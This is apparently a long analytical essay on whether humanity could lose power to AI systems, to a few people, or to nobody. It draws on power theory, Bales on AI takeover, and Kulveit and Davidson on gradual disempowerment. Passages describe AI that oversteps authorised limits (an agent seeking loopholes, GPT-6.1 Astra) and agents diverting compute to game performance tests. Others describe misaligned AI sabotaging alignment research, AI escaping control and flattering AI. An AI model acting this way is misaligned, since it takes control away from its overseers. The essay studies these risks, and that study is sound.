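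If AI could do both the work and the managing, people could no longer stop it by going on strike, and its owners could restrain it only while they kept effective control. Today's systems are far from this. They need people to supply chips and electricity, and people own them and can generally switch them off. How much AI depends on people matters more than how much it resembles capital, because a system that still needs people can't escape their control for long.

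The other main difference is that an AI system has a developer who can retrain it, which makes AI look easier to control than capital. Nobody designed capital to grow, and no single person or institution can change its aim. A mill owner who decided that growth was a mistake could change only her own mill, while a change Anthropic made to Claude could reach all of Claude's users within days.

But having a goal can also make a system harder to stop. When Parliament restricts working hours, thousands of owners may look for loopholes, but capital can't look for them itself. An AI system with a goal could, as the imagined benefits agent did. If people failed to control AI, they might be left with an outcome that the system had selected, rather than one that nobody chose, as happens with capital.

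The market also influences the goals developers choose for an AI system. Customers want agents that persist with difficult tasks, but persistence can conflict with staying within authorised limits, as it did in GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that trained only for caution might lose business to one that did not. Competition can therefore affect what AI systems aim at as well as how many tasks people give them, and developers may design a goal other than the one they would have preferred.

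### Without the theory of value

Marx based much of this on a *labour theory of value*. In this theory, a commodity's value depends on the labour time normally needed to produce it, and profit comes from labour that the owner doesn't pay for. Most economists today reject the theory. They explain prices by supply and demand and count machines and natural resources as productive in their own right.

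Someone who doesn't believe that labour is the source of all value, or that mill owners steal from weavers, can still accept the mechanism that matters for AI. The cloth example relies only on costs, prices and the fact that firms which lose money eventually close. It shows how owners can have power over workers while having little choice about what their industry does. Emerson's account of dependence explains why workers put up with that power.

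The same reader would have to give up Postone's claim that labour itself dominates people, at least in the form he gave it, and would treat "automatic subject" as a figure of speech. She would also want evidence of how competitive an industry is, such as its profit margins and what happened to firms that held back, before she believed that its owners had no choice.

Rejecting the theory makes an economy without human workers easier to imagine. If only human labour creates new value, full automation should sooner or later leave capital with no source of profit, so *Inhuman Power* has to ask whether a machine could count as a worker. On the ordinary view, profit does not depend on the answer. A fully automated firm makes a profit whenever its customers pay more than its costs, and those customers could be other automated firms.

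## Whether one party's loss of power must be another's gain

If automated firms came to sell mostly to one another, people would lose much of their influence over the economy. The firms' owners, or the AI systems that ran the firms, wouldn't necessarily gain whatever influence everyone else lost, because power might disappear rather than change hands.

Power is *constant-sum* if the total always stays the same, so that one party's gain equals the losses of others. Many writers call this "zero-sum", because the gains and losses add up to zero. Power is *variable-sum* if the total can grow or shrink, so everyone may gain or lose power together.

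### Power as a fixed total

The constant-sum idea is very old. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read 2012), a political scientist's review of the dispute, cites research on traditional Javanese thought, which held that the universe contained a constant quantity of power and that a ruler could concentrate it in himself only by reducing it elsewhere. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that a man's power is simply the amount by which it exceeds another's, because equal powers cancel out. Robert Gilpin, a theorist of international relations, argued in 1975 that two states can both grow richer, but one can gain power only if another loses it.

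Hobbes and Gilpin treat power as an advantage over somebody else, which keeps its total constant. If one country has 100 tanks and its rival has 80, and each buys another 50, both can do more damage, but the lead is still 20. Emerson's *power advantage* also has a constant total, since A's advantage over B is B's disadvantage. But the total of what Emerson calls power can change. If two people who were desperate for each other's approval both stop caring about it, each loses power over the other, and nobody has to gain any.

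### Parsons against Mills

The sociologist Talcott Parsons seems to have introduced the term "zero-sum" into the study of power in 1957, in an attack on fellow sociologist C. Wright Mills. Mills had argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small, privileged and irresponsible class was gaining more and more of the real power in the United States. Parsons disputed some of the facts, but he also objected to Mills's concept of power. He thought Mills saw power only as a means for one group to get what it wants by preventing others from getting what they want.

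Parsons thought that assuming one party's gain in power must be another's loss was like studying wealth by asking only who has how much of it. People have to produce wealth before anyone can divide it, and he believed that societies likewise produce power to pursue common goals.

He may have been unfair to Mills. *Individuality and Society*, a thesis on social theory, quotes Mills writing in 1959 that in some societies the means of power are decentralised, and countless small actions change society without anyone intending it. Mills calls history in such societies "drift". In other societies, he says, the means of power are so large and centralised that a few people can change the conditions under which everyone else lives. A new elite of this kind would control things that nobody had controlled before. If its society went back to drifting, the elite would lose that control and nobody else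 would gain it.

### Power as credit

Parsons set out his own theory in 1963, defining power as, roughly, a general capacity to get people to carry out binding obligations, where collective goals justify the obligations and anyone who refuses can expect enforcement. A tax authority has power in this sense, but a mugger doesn't, because Parsons did not count threats without legitimate justification as power.

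He compared power to money, and the creation of power to bank lending. Suppose people deposit $1,000 in a bank, and the bank lends $800 of it to a builder. The depositors can still spend their $1,000, and the builder can spend $800, so there is now $1,800 where there was $1,000. This works as long as the depositors do not all want their money at once. If they do, the bank has to call in its loans, and the extra $800 disappears without going to anyone.

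A government can expand its power in a similar way when citizens trust it enough to accept new obligations. Parsons's example was the New Deal, which greatly enlarged the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s. *Individuality and Society* compares his view to the economic argument that competing firms can't keep prices at a level that would benefit them all unless something compels or induces each one to do so. The Staffordshire pottery firms were in the same position until the law on child labour enabled them to act together.

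Power can also collapse when people lose confidence. Parsons thought this had happened in the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations of communism undermined the trust on which legitimate power depends. On a smaller scale, a town's reservoir might last the summer if 900 of its 1,000 households obey a rationing order. They obey because they expect the others to. Once enough of them stop, the rest have little reason to go without water. The council can then no longer ration it, and no household has gained the ability to make the water last.

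Parsons accepted that one person's gain in power can be another's loss, but he treated this as a special case. It occurs when a political system only carries out its routine duties and nobody creates new commitments.

### What Parsons leaves out

Critics soon objected that power is less like money than Parsons thought. In *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, Chazel (1964) argued that power rests on control of force that exists before any law recognises it, and that power, unlike money, creates a hierarchy among people.

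The sociologist Anthony Giddens made a broader criticism in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), calling Parsons's treatment at least as partisan as the view it was meant to replace. He argued that authoritative decisions very often serve particular groups, and that a society's "collective" goals may themselves result from conflicts between parties with unequal power. Parsons took the goals as given, so he left those conflicts out of his account of power. But Giddens did not return to the view that the total amount of power is fixed, since he accepted that creating positions of leadership in a group can generate power that serves the aims of most members.

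Lukes (2021) similarly complains in *Power*, first published in 1974, that Parsons considers only "power to" and ignores "power over". Lukes's original definition has the opposite limitation. Under it, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests, and cooperation without any conflict of interest counts as "influence". By this definition, a council that rationed water to everyone's benefit had no power to lose. Lukes later adopted a broader definition that includes effects that are good for people.

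The criticism of Parsons matters for AI because, under his definition, one party can take control from another without gaining power. Suppose a general uses military robots to overthrow an elected government, then rules by threats, and everyone in the country obeys him. In Parsons's terms, the government has lost its power, but the general has not gained any, because nothing legitimate justifies his threats.

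### Read's requirements for a better theory

Read finds that the constant-sum idea often entered research through its methods. Dahl defines power as getting people to do things they would not otherwise do. This does not require anyone to lose, since a good teacher does it with students. But to apply the definition, researchers had to know what people would have done otherwise, and they assumed that people would have followed their own preferences or interests. They therefore looked for power in conflicts, where winners and losers are easy to see.

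Read agrees with Parsons that the total amount of power can change but objects that Parsons never explains who ends up with it. He compares Parsons to an economist who can track national income but cannot say what a typical household earns. The historical sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the first states, around 3000 BC. Their rulers organised people to do things no group could do before, but most of those people then had little chance of leaving. Read would not call this a positive-sum outcome. He also points out that Parsons's theory would not refute Mills even if it were correct, because an elite can gain power while the total falls.

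Read argues that a better theory must allow for mutual gains, gains at other people's expense and losses on all sides, without assuming that any of these is normal. It must also trace changes in the total amount of power to particular people and groups. He does not require that everybody gain, because this would rule out any reform that took power from the most privileged. His article sets out these requirements but does not provide the theory.

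In his doctoral dissertation, *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), Read had already argued that everyone could in principle gain power at the same time, if power means the capacity to carry out one's intentions and not just control over others.

### Does AI's gain have to be humanity's loss?

The same distinction is central to the philosopher Adam Bales's work on AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that people who write about takeover have concentrated on whether AI systems could gain vast power. They have paid less attention to why humans would then lose theirs. A simple argument might seem to fill the gap:

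1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore other parties, probably including humans, will lose power.

Bales calls the property in the first premise a *dual nature*. He avoids the term "zero-sum" because anyone who uses it may have to show that the winner gains the same thing the loser loses, or find a common scale for measuring both.

He argues that the simple argument uses "power" in two senses, meaning "power over" others in the first premise and "power to" do things in the second. The first premise is plausible for "power over", since nobody can dominate unless somebody else is dominated. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. Those resources give a system "power to", which one party can gain without another losing it. For example, a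 researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients who recover can do more too.

Even having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. So, strictly speaking, the first premise holds only for illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination.

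Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment:

- *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power. Bales concentrates on cases in which somebody actually exercises the power, though some philosophers think it is enough that somebody could.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, for example by getting food and shelter or forming relationships.
- *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation.

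People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The humans might live well and run their own affairs, so they would not be incapacitated, but they would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy. Bales leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

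### The premises that would repair the argument

The simple argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. AI systems might seek power over humans to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building competitors. This argument requires what Bales calls a *Goldilocks zone*, in which AI systems are capable enough to control people but not so capable that human labour is useless to them and human resistance is harmless. AI may pass through such a zone if it improves gradually, but it is also possible that any system able to control humanity would have nothing to gain from doing so.

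The argument is also strongest if an AI system gains more from force than from trade. A system that attacks people risks retaliation from them, perhaps with help from other AI systems. If it pays them instead, it gets their work and gives them a reason to keep the peace. Bales notes that trade can also give one side power over the other, but then the argument needs an explanation of how this would happen between AI systems and humans.

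Another argument for the conclusion does not require AI systems to control anybody. They might reduce what people can do by acquiring land, energy or factories that people need. Whether acquiring resources has this effect depends partly on how the systems do it. A system that invented a better way of mining might leave more metal for everyone, but one that bought up a scarce metal would leave less for others.

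Bales thinks that extreme incapacitation or disenfranchisement is most plausible if some AI systems have *broadly-scoped goals*, which cover long periods and large scales. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, always has a use for more resources, while one whose task is to decide within a minute whether to buy a particular share has no obvious use for a power station. A system with unlimited aims might take what people need even if they were no threat and had nothing to offer, so the Goldilocks zone does not matter here.

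Both repairs to the argument also assume that some AI systems will be driven by goals, that these goals will reward seeking power, and that people will not be able to make the goals safe. Bales considers the existing case for such premises speculative, though he does not claim they are false. He accepts that the case for human disempowerment would be relatively strong if the strongest of them were true.

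He mostly sets aside another possibility, that AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer understand it well enough to shape what happens. He counts this as disempowerment too. It would not require any AI system to seize power or any person to gain what others had lost.

### Three voters and an automatic process

A small voting example shows how power can disappear. Three voters decide a question by majority, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. A voter is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 0.5. Dahl's measure gives the same answer, because changing her vote from no to yes raises the chance that the proposal passes from 0.25 to 0.75. The three voters' probabilities of being decisive add up to 1.5, which is more than 1 because both members of the majority are decisive whenever the vote is two to one.

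If an automatic process settles the matter 80 per cent of the time, the votes count only in the other 20 per cent. Each voter is then decisive with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and these probabilities add up to 0.3.

| | Each voter | Fourth person | Total for all people | Each voter's share of the voters' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 0.5 | None | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Process that nobody commands | 0.1 | None | 0.3 | 1/3 |
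| Process that a fourth person commands | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1/3 |

If the process draws lots, the voters together lose 1.2 and nobody gains anything. If a fourth person tells the process what to choose, she has 0.8, and the instrument view describes the situation exactly. Even then, she gains less than the voters lose.

The process might instead select whichever result serves an aim of its own, with nobody able to correct it in time. That would be an example of what the holder view describes, and the process would hold the 0.8. Each voter's power is 0.1 in all of these versions, so she can't tell from her loss whether a person, a machine or nobody has gained. She would have to find out how the process selects a result and who can change the process. If any two voters could switch it off before its decision took effect, the three of them would still have control but might not be using it.

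The voters have lost power even if it makes no sense to add up their probabilities of being decisive. When all three agreed, they used to get their way every time, and now their agreement determines the result only one time in five. Their power as a group has fallen by four fifths, and so has each voter's individual power.

A process that always chose what the voters wanted would satisfy them completely. In Dowding's terms, though, they would be lucky rather than powerful, because each would still be decisive only one time in ten.

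### How shares hide the loss

Analysts often *normalise* measures of voting power, which means dividing each voter's figure by the total so that the shares add up to one. Before the process arrives, each voter's share is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. Afterwards it is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, also one third. The share would still be one third if the process settled 99.9 per cent of decisions. It is undefined only when the process settles every decision, because the calculation is then zero divided by zero.

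These shares show that no voter has gained an advantage over the others, but they don't show that all three have lost most of their influence. Similarly, if every government lost control of its economy to the same degree, a ranking of governments by power would not change.

Adding the fourth person to the calculation makes the loss visible. Her share is 0.8 ÷ 1.1, or about 73 per cent, and each voter's falls to about 9 per cent. But this works only because she has gained something. Shares have to add up to one, so nobody's share can fall unless somebody else's rises, and the method will miss any loss from which nobody gains.

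### Conceptions that allow a loss with no winner

Whether humanity could lose power without anyone gaining it therefore depends first on what "power" means.

| Conception of power | Is a loss with no winner possible? |
|---|---|
| A fixed total, or shares that add up to one | No, by definition |
| An advantage over a rival | No, by definition |
| Domination | No, unless structures can dominate |
| Dahl's measure, or Emerson's dependence | Yes |
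| Power to, including the capacities lost in incapacitation and disenfranchisement | Yes |
| Parsons's collective capacity | Yes, but some apparent cases have a winner who rules by force |

Domination requires a party that dominates, but that party doesn't have to be human. If humanity were dominated and no person had gained from it, an AI system might be the one with the power. Haslanger thinks that structures can oppress people, and someone who agrees could say instead that everyone is dominated by the arrangement itself rather than by any agent.

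It is less clear whether disenfranchisement requires another party to gain power. Bales introduces it as a situation in which AI systems play the main part in deciding how society develops, which suggests that they gain the power humans lose. But he then says that humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. That would also be true if nobody had any influence over it, as in the drift that Mills described.

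A conception of power can allow such a loss without making it likely, since how likely it is depends on the facts. But assuming that the total amount of power is fixed can lead people on either side of the debate about AI to the wrong conclusion. Someone who sees that the three voters have lost power, and finds no person who has gained it, may decide that the machine must have it. Those who are sure that machines can't hold power may keep looking for a hidden fourth person. Neither side will think to check whether the process is just drawing lots.

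## Whether humanity can lose power without any human gaining it

If three voters let a lottery decide in place of their votes, they all lose power and nobody gains it, but they have little reason to do this. Humanity would also need a reason to give up its power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary incentives provide one. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

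### The argument in six claims

The argument consists of six claims about economies, cultures and states. None of them depends on AI being an instrument of human power, and most do not depend on AI holding power in its own right either.

| Claim | Which view it needs |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want. | Neither |
| They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. | Neither |
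| If they need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and they may drift away from what people want. | Neither |
| Where they already reward harmful outcomes, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do, reaping the rewards and making the harm worse. | Neither if the AI's owners keep the rewards, but the holder view if AI systems keep them |
| Trouble in one of them can spread to the others. | Neither |
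| If they all drift, humans could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves. | Neither if some humans keep their power; if none do, either the holder view or a loss with no winner |

The claim about human work matters most. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Most customers who buy coffee have the money to do so because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to need their citizens less, as rentier states do.

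Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing the profits from AI to give everybody an income, would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies that profit from AI would have the money and the motive to influence policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

The last claim is ambiguous. If most people lose their influence and a few keep it, the instrument view could be entirely right, with AI as the instrument of those few. If all humans lose their influence while automated firms and agencies continue to shape people's lives, either AI systems hold power or nobody does.

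### Becoming richer while losing influence

Suppose people direct 90 of the 100 units an economy produces. Decades later it produces 10,000 units, and people direct 300. They direct more than three times as much, but their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 3 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, and it may be hard to notice because growth and living standards look excellent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar "Hollow Economy", in which booming activity hides the loss of human control.

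Relative disempowerment can happen in culture too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work than before and to reach a wider audience. Their cultures are in some ways thriving, yet these peoples have little influence on the states they live in.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. If incomes triple but AI-run firms bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people can afford less of both. In a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, described how this might happen. A family might live in luxury on an acre of land until the rest of society came to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same acre could support millions of artificial minds. He compared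 the family's situation to that of older people pushed by property taxes out of houses larger than they need.

Relative disempowerment resembles what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment resembles incapacitation. The example of the growing economy also assumes that no human controls the other 9,700 units, but they might belong to a few very rich people.

### Davidson's objection

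Tom Davidson, first author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks AI is more likely to leave power with a few people than with none. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that most people could lose their power in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. But he finds little in their paper to show that everyone would, unless AI is misaligned.

People could lose their wages and still control the economy. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, because people can build more computers quickly. Governments could also tax the wages at more than 50 per cent. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead anyone to let AI systems own capital. An investor can compete just as well if she keeps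 ownership of her money and lets an AI manage it without checking in.

His argument about culture follows from this. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still decide what to pay for. Some will fall for harmful content, as they do now, but they will visibly do worse than others, and he expects people to copy those who flourish.

Davidson agrees that governments will have less reason to look after citizens whose work they don't need. But somebody will still run the governments of the United States and China and the leading AI companies. He thinks only dozens of people control these organisations, that truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were going to lose power, and that such a small group could agree to avoid it. He finds it hard to see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories would end up powerless.

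Davidson therefore thinks the likely outcome is extreme power for a few people. Unlike an AI-enabled coup, this doesn't require anyone to plot. The few let markets and competition take their course, and everyone else loses influence. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He had spent only a couple of days on the question and called his notes very rough, so the figure is only a loose indication of his view.

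He also doubts that people need to work on the problem now. A gradual loss of power would give them time to understand it and respond, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could react. The argument is also strongest if AI stays somewhat misaligned for a long time without seeking power, and he thinks that situation may not last. Fairly well-aligned systems could do a huge amount of research on aligning their successors. Badly misaligned ones might sabotage that research, but then the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

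### Whether owners would keep their power

Part of the disagreement is about what "solving alignment" means. Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson online that total disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He accepts that it would not happen if "aligned" means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson is much less worried than Kulveit even if AI is aligned only in the first sense.

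Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may keep their formal authority but end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see their loss of power coming and change the AI's goals. One possible answer is that officials who agree the goals are wrong may still disagree about what should replace them.

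Competition could push even people at the top to hand power to AI. In the same discussion, another co-author imagines a leader who accepts a deal in which she is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI does as it pleases with everything she controlled. Leaders who refuse such deals might fall behind, so even those who care about the distant future would feel pressure to accept. No AI has to be misaligned for this to happen, because each does what its owner agreed to. But it requires fierce competition, and a few dozen leaders should find it easier to restrain themselves than a hundred mill owners would. Restraint may still be difficult for the United States and China, which have no parliament above them like the one that could bind all the Staffordshire potters.

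Davidson expects rivals to cooperate because they will deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other for cheating. The threat of punishment works less well if cheating once could decide who dominates for good, because the other side would have no later chance to retaliate. Each side would then have a strong reason to cheat first.

Two formal models from 2026 help show what competition might do. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy of many identical firms that people own and AI agents run. Each agent values profit, but it also values its score on a task nobody authorised. For example, an agent that should be writing software might use computing capacity to pass performance tests without delivering the software. It diverts capacity until the profit lost by diverting more would matter more to it than the gain in its score. The model assumes,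 rather than shows, that workers and owners keep the same fraction of their previous income after a large loss, so owning the firms does not protect the owners. It also assumes that the agents have an aim their owners don't share, so it fits Davidson's view that the convincing versions of the argument need misalignment.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that competition among AI systems can help people. When several AI systems want what humans supply, they bid against each other, and the human share rises until the winning AI is no better off than when it started. If that starting position were worth 70 out of a total of 100, people could get at most 30. They would get less if the systems were copies of one model, which might bargain as a single party. Goodwill towards people might not solve this, because if several AI systems cared about human welfare,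 each would prefer that another provide for it.

### Owning AI in name only

Wiblin put it to Duvenaud that if humans own all the AI systems, all the profit flows back to humans, who should be richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, but largely missed out on the new wealth. English kings also once held nearly all the power and became figureheads. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, although the king has little say in how the government spends it.

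These examples show that owners and rulers can lose power to other people, such as entrepreneurs and members of parliament, but not that power can be lost without any human gaining it. A commenter on Davidson's notes also points out that kings did not simply let their power slip away. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and a revolt removed James II. If AI took power in the same way, it would look more like the violent takeover that Kulveit and colleagues say is not necessary for humanity to lose power.

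A better reason to doubt that ownership would protect people is that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but if nobody will pay for her work, she has no way to recover. Duvenaud adds that many of the leading AI companies are private, so ordinary people cannot buy shares in them directly. But this restriction excludes AI systems at least as firmly, so the likely winners are the humans who can invest.

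Wiblin suggested that AI systems might come to own wealth themselves, because if they became more numerous, productive and charismatic than people, it might be hard to deny them legal rights forever. Duvenaud agreed that denying them rights would be unstable. If he is right, AI systems would gain the power that humanity lost. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small part of the income. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud sees a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That figure isn't an estimate of the chance that humanity loses power and nobody gains it, because he thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover.

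Voting raises the same problem as ownership. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI systems should act through a kind of corporation, answers worries about disempowerment partly by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that humans will keep their votes and formal authority while actual power migrates to "optimization processes". This prediction shows why the right to vote is weak evidence of control, and why it matters more whether governments can still carry out what voters choose. "Migrates" may be the wrong word, however, since the three voters' power didn't have to pass to anyone or anything else when the lottery arrived.

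### When culture changes what owners want

An owner can keep full control of her wealth and still serve other people's ends if they have shaped what she wants. Kulveit thinks Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed when culture largely creates them. He says that anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money, influence American politics on X and even what Elon Musk believes. Davidson replies that people will own the AI that produces culture, and that Musk remains exceptionally productive whatever he reads. Kulveit's example shows that wealth does not protect someone from other people's ideas, but the influence again comes from people.

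*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the place where disempowerment starts, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Bad values lead to bad politics, bad politics to weak regulation, and weak regulation to more AI in culture. Davidson points out that the same links could also carry good values from one domain to the next. Much depends on whether people can still tell good advice from flattery. Sharma and colleagues worry that teams of people and AI could outcompete people who work alone, even if the AI has distorted its human partners' judgement. Important work would then increasingly reflect values that the people doing it do not really hold.

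It is hard to measure such a loss, because people whose values have changed may be satisfied. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal model of one person who takes advice from an AI, deals with this by judging results according to her original aims. Its index is

*Dis* = *V*(alone) − *V*(with advice),

where both values measure how well she can be expected to do by the standards she started with. If she could have reached 10 alone and reaches 7 with the AI, she has lost 3, even if she now says that 7 is all she ever wanted. The paper models a person whose aims stay the same while her ability to achieve them declines, and leaves changes in the aims themselves for later work. Using her original aims also has a drawback, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

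### Machines that nobody can afford to switch off

People might lose power permanently even if AI systems always shut down on request. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), Gideon Futerman, writing as GideonF, assumes that developers know how to build systems that do not resist shutdown, though not every developer has to use the method. He describes eight paths, which leave different parties in power.

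| Path | Who would probably hold power |
|---|---|
| A few people who can switch the systems off keep everyone else out. | Those people |
| People in charge give up the off-switch, because they think AI deserves to rule or fear that others will misuse the switch. | AI systems |
| Competition leads somebody to build a system that seeks power anyway. | AI systems |
| The law gives AI rights, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. | AI systems, if they use the rights for aims of their own |
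| Culture that AI dominates turns people or AI systems against human control. | AI systems or nobody |
| Society depends on AI so heavily that a shutdown would be a catastrophe. | Nobody, or the people who profit from it |
| Organisations that use the off-switch lose to those that never do. | Nobody, or the AI systems that run the winners |
| People never manage to agree on a joint shutdown. | Nobody |

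Humanity could lose power without any human gaining it even if every AI obeyed. Suppose that shutting down its AI would cost a firm 30 units a year if its rivals kept theirs running, but only 5 if they all shut down together. Every firm might prefer the joint shutdown and still leave its systems on. Each firm can shut down its AI, but doing so alone would ruin it, so no firm can change the industry's direction by itself.

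In what he presents as an early draft, Futerman defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Davidmanheim, a commenter on the post, objects that it is unclear how much control humanity has now. Even a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, and AI has little to do with that. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity has no central authority or explicit goals. It therefore defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, and says that many small, often sensible decisions to delegate can wear this capacity away. By that definition, people who can't close a data centre this year still have some control if they can change the law within ten years.

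### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks that people would fight back long before the end of any of these paths. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. Expectations alone can cause upheaval, just as a rumour can make a bank fail. People might organise against AI because they expect it to take their jobs and political power, well before it could do so.

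His criticism is a strong objection to the idea that human power would decline smoothly, because governments and companies still need people's work, as the Shah's government did in 1978. But resistance might come too late or backfire. Duvenaud expects many unemployed people to become full-time activists and governments to respond by restricting their freedoms, so in his account people resist but lose.

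If a government defeated its citizens, people might still lead that government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power alone is not permanent disempowerment, and that any account of how permanent disempowerment could happen must explain why the ways of correcting the problem fail. If no human gains power, the account must explain why they fail for presidents and chief executives as well as ordinary citizens.

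### Davidson's strongest version of the argument

Davidson tried to give such an explanation himself. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt those companies' models for customers. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are persistently misaligned. Their owners have to use them to stay competitive, and the systems spend more than 99 per cent of what they produce on aims that are worthless to people.

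An owner might let an AI keep most of what it produces because he would still end up richer than other people. If a careful owner's AI produces 1 unit of wealth and gives her all of it, while a rival's AI produces 1,000 and gives him 5, he becomes five times as rich as she does. If everyone copies him, people end up with half a per cent of what the economy produces. Davidson expects them to adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. They might stop caring about what happens in twenty years, or come to think that AI should succeed humanity. They would not want AI that told them they were squandering the future, so companies would stop offering it.

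The leaders might fail to stop this because there would be hundreds of them and none would expect to die from it. They would also have trouble checking one another's promises. To verify that another country's AI would keep an agreement, a government's AI would have to inspect the other AI's code and training data. The other country would refuse, because it could not verify the inspecting AI either.

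Davidson considers this a coherent threat, though he doubts that beliefs would change so much. In this version, the AI systems would direct nearly all resources towards their own aims, and nobody could correct them. They would therefore hold power, even though they never sought it.

Davidson's scenario in which alignment is solved comes closer to that. Companies could build truthful AI but sell flattering AI instead, because customers prefer it and truthful AI makes the companies look bad. Managers and officials might come to believe their own marketing, and no AI would warn them of a disaster that nobody wanted. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks it unlikely, because AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check, employees have strong reasons to want the truth, and a company could use truthful models internally while selling something else.

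### When handing over decisions might be good

Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might do better in all these respects. He compares insisting on human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand over control to AI that is truly aligned.

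Duvenaud answers that people don't have to decide now what the best future would be. As long as they stay in control, they can create a civilisation of artificial minds later if they decide they want one, but if they lose it, they have to hope that competition happens to produce something they would have chosen.

Whether people lose power by handing decisions to AI depends largely on whether they can take those decisions back. A woman who lets an adviser manage her savings keeps her power over them if she can dismiss him and would find out if he served her badly. If she can never dismiss him, she may still get excellent returns, but in Dowding's terms she is lucky rather than powerful. Davidson could reply that being lucky is better than making one's own mistakes. Many people might agree if the AI were certain to stay aligned, but it is hard to be that certain about a decision nobody can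 reverse.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Humanity's loss could leave a few people in power, AI systems in power, or nobody.

A *human winner* requires AI that does what a few people want, and those people must keep effective control of it while they deal with their rivals. An *AI holder* requires AI systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can correct in time. These systems may have escaped control, or people may have willingly given them rights and resources. Power has *no holder* if competition or dependence prevents anyone from changing course alone, people cannot do so together, and no AI system is steering the result.

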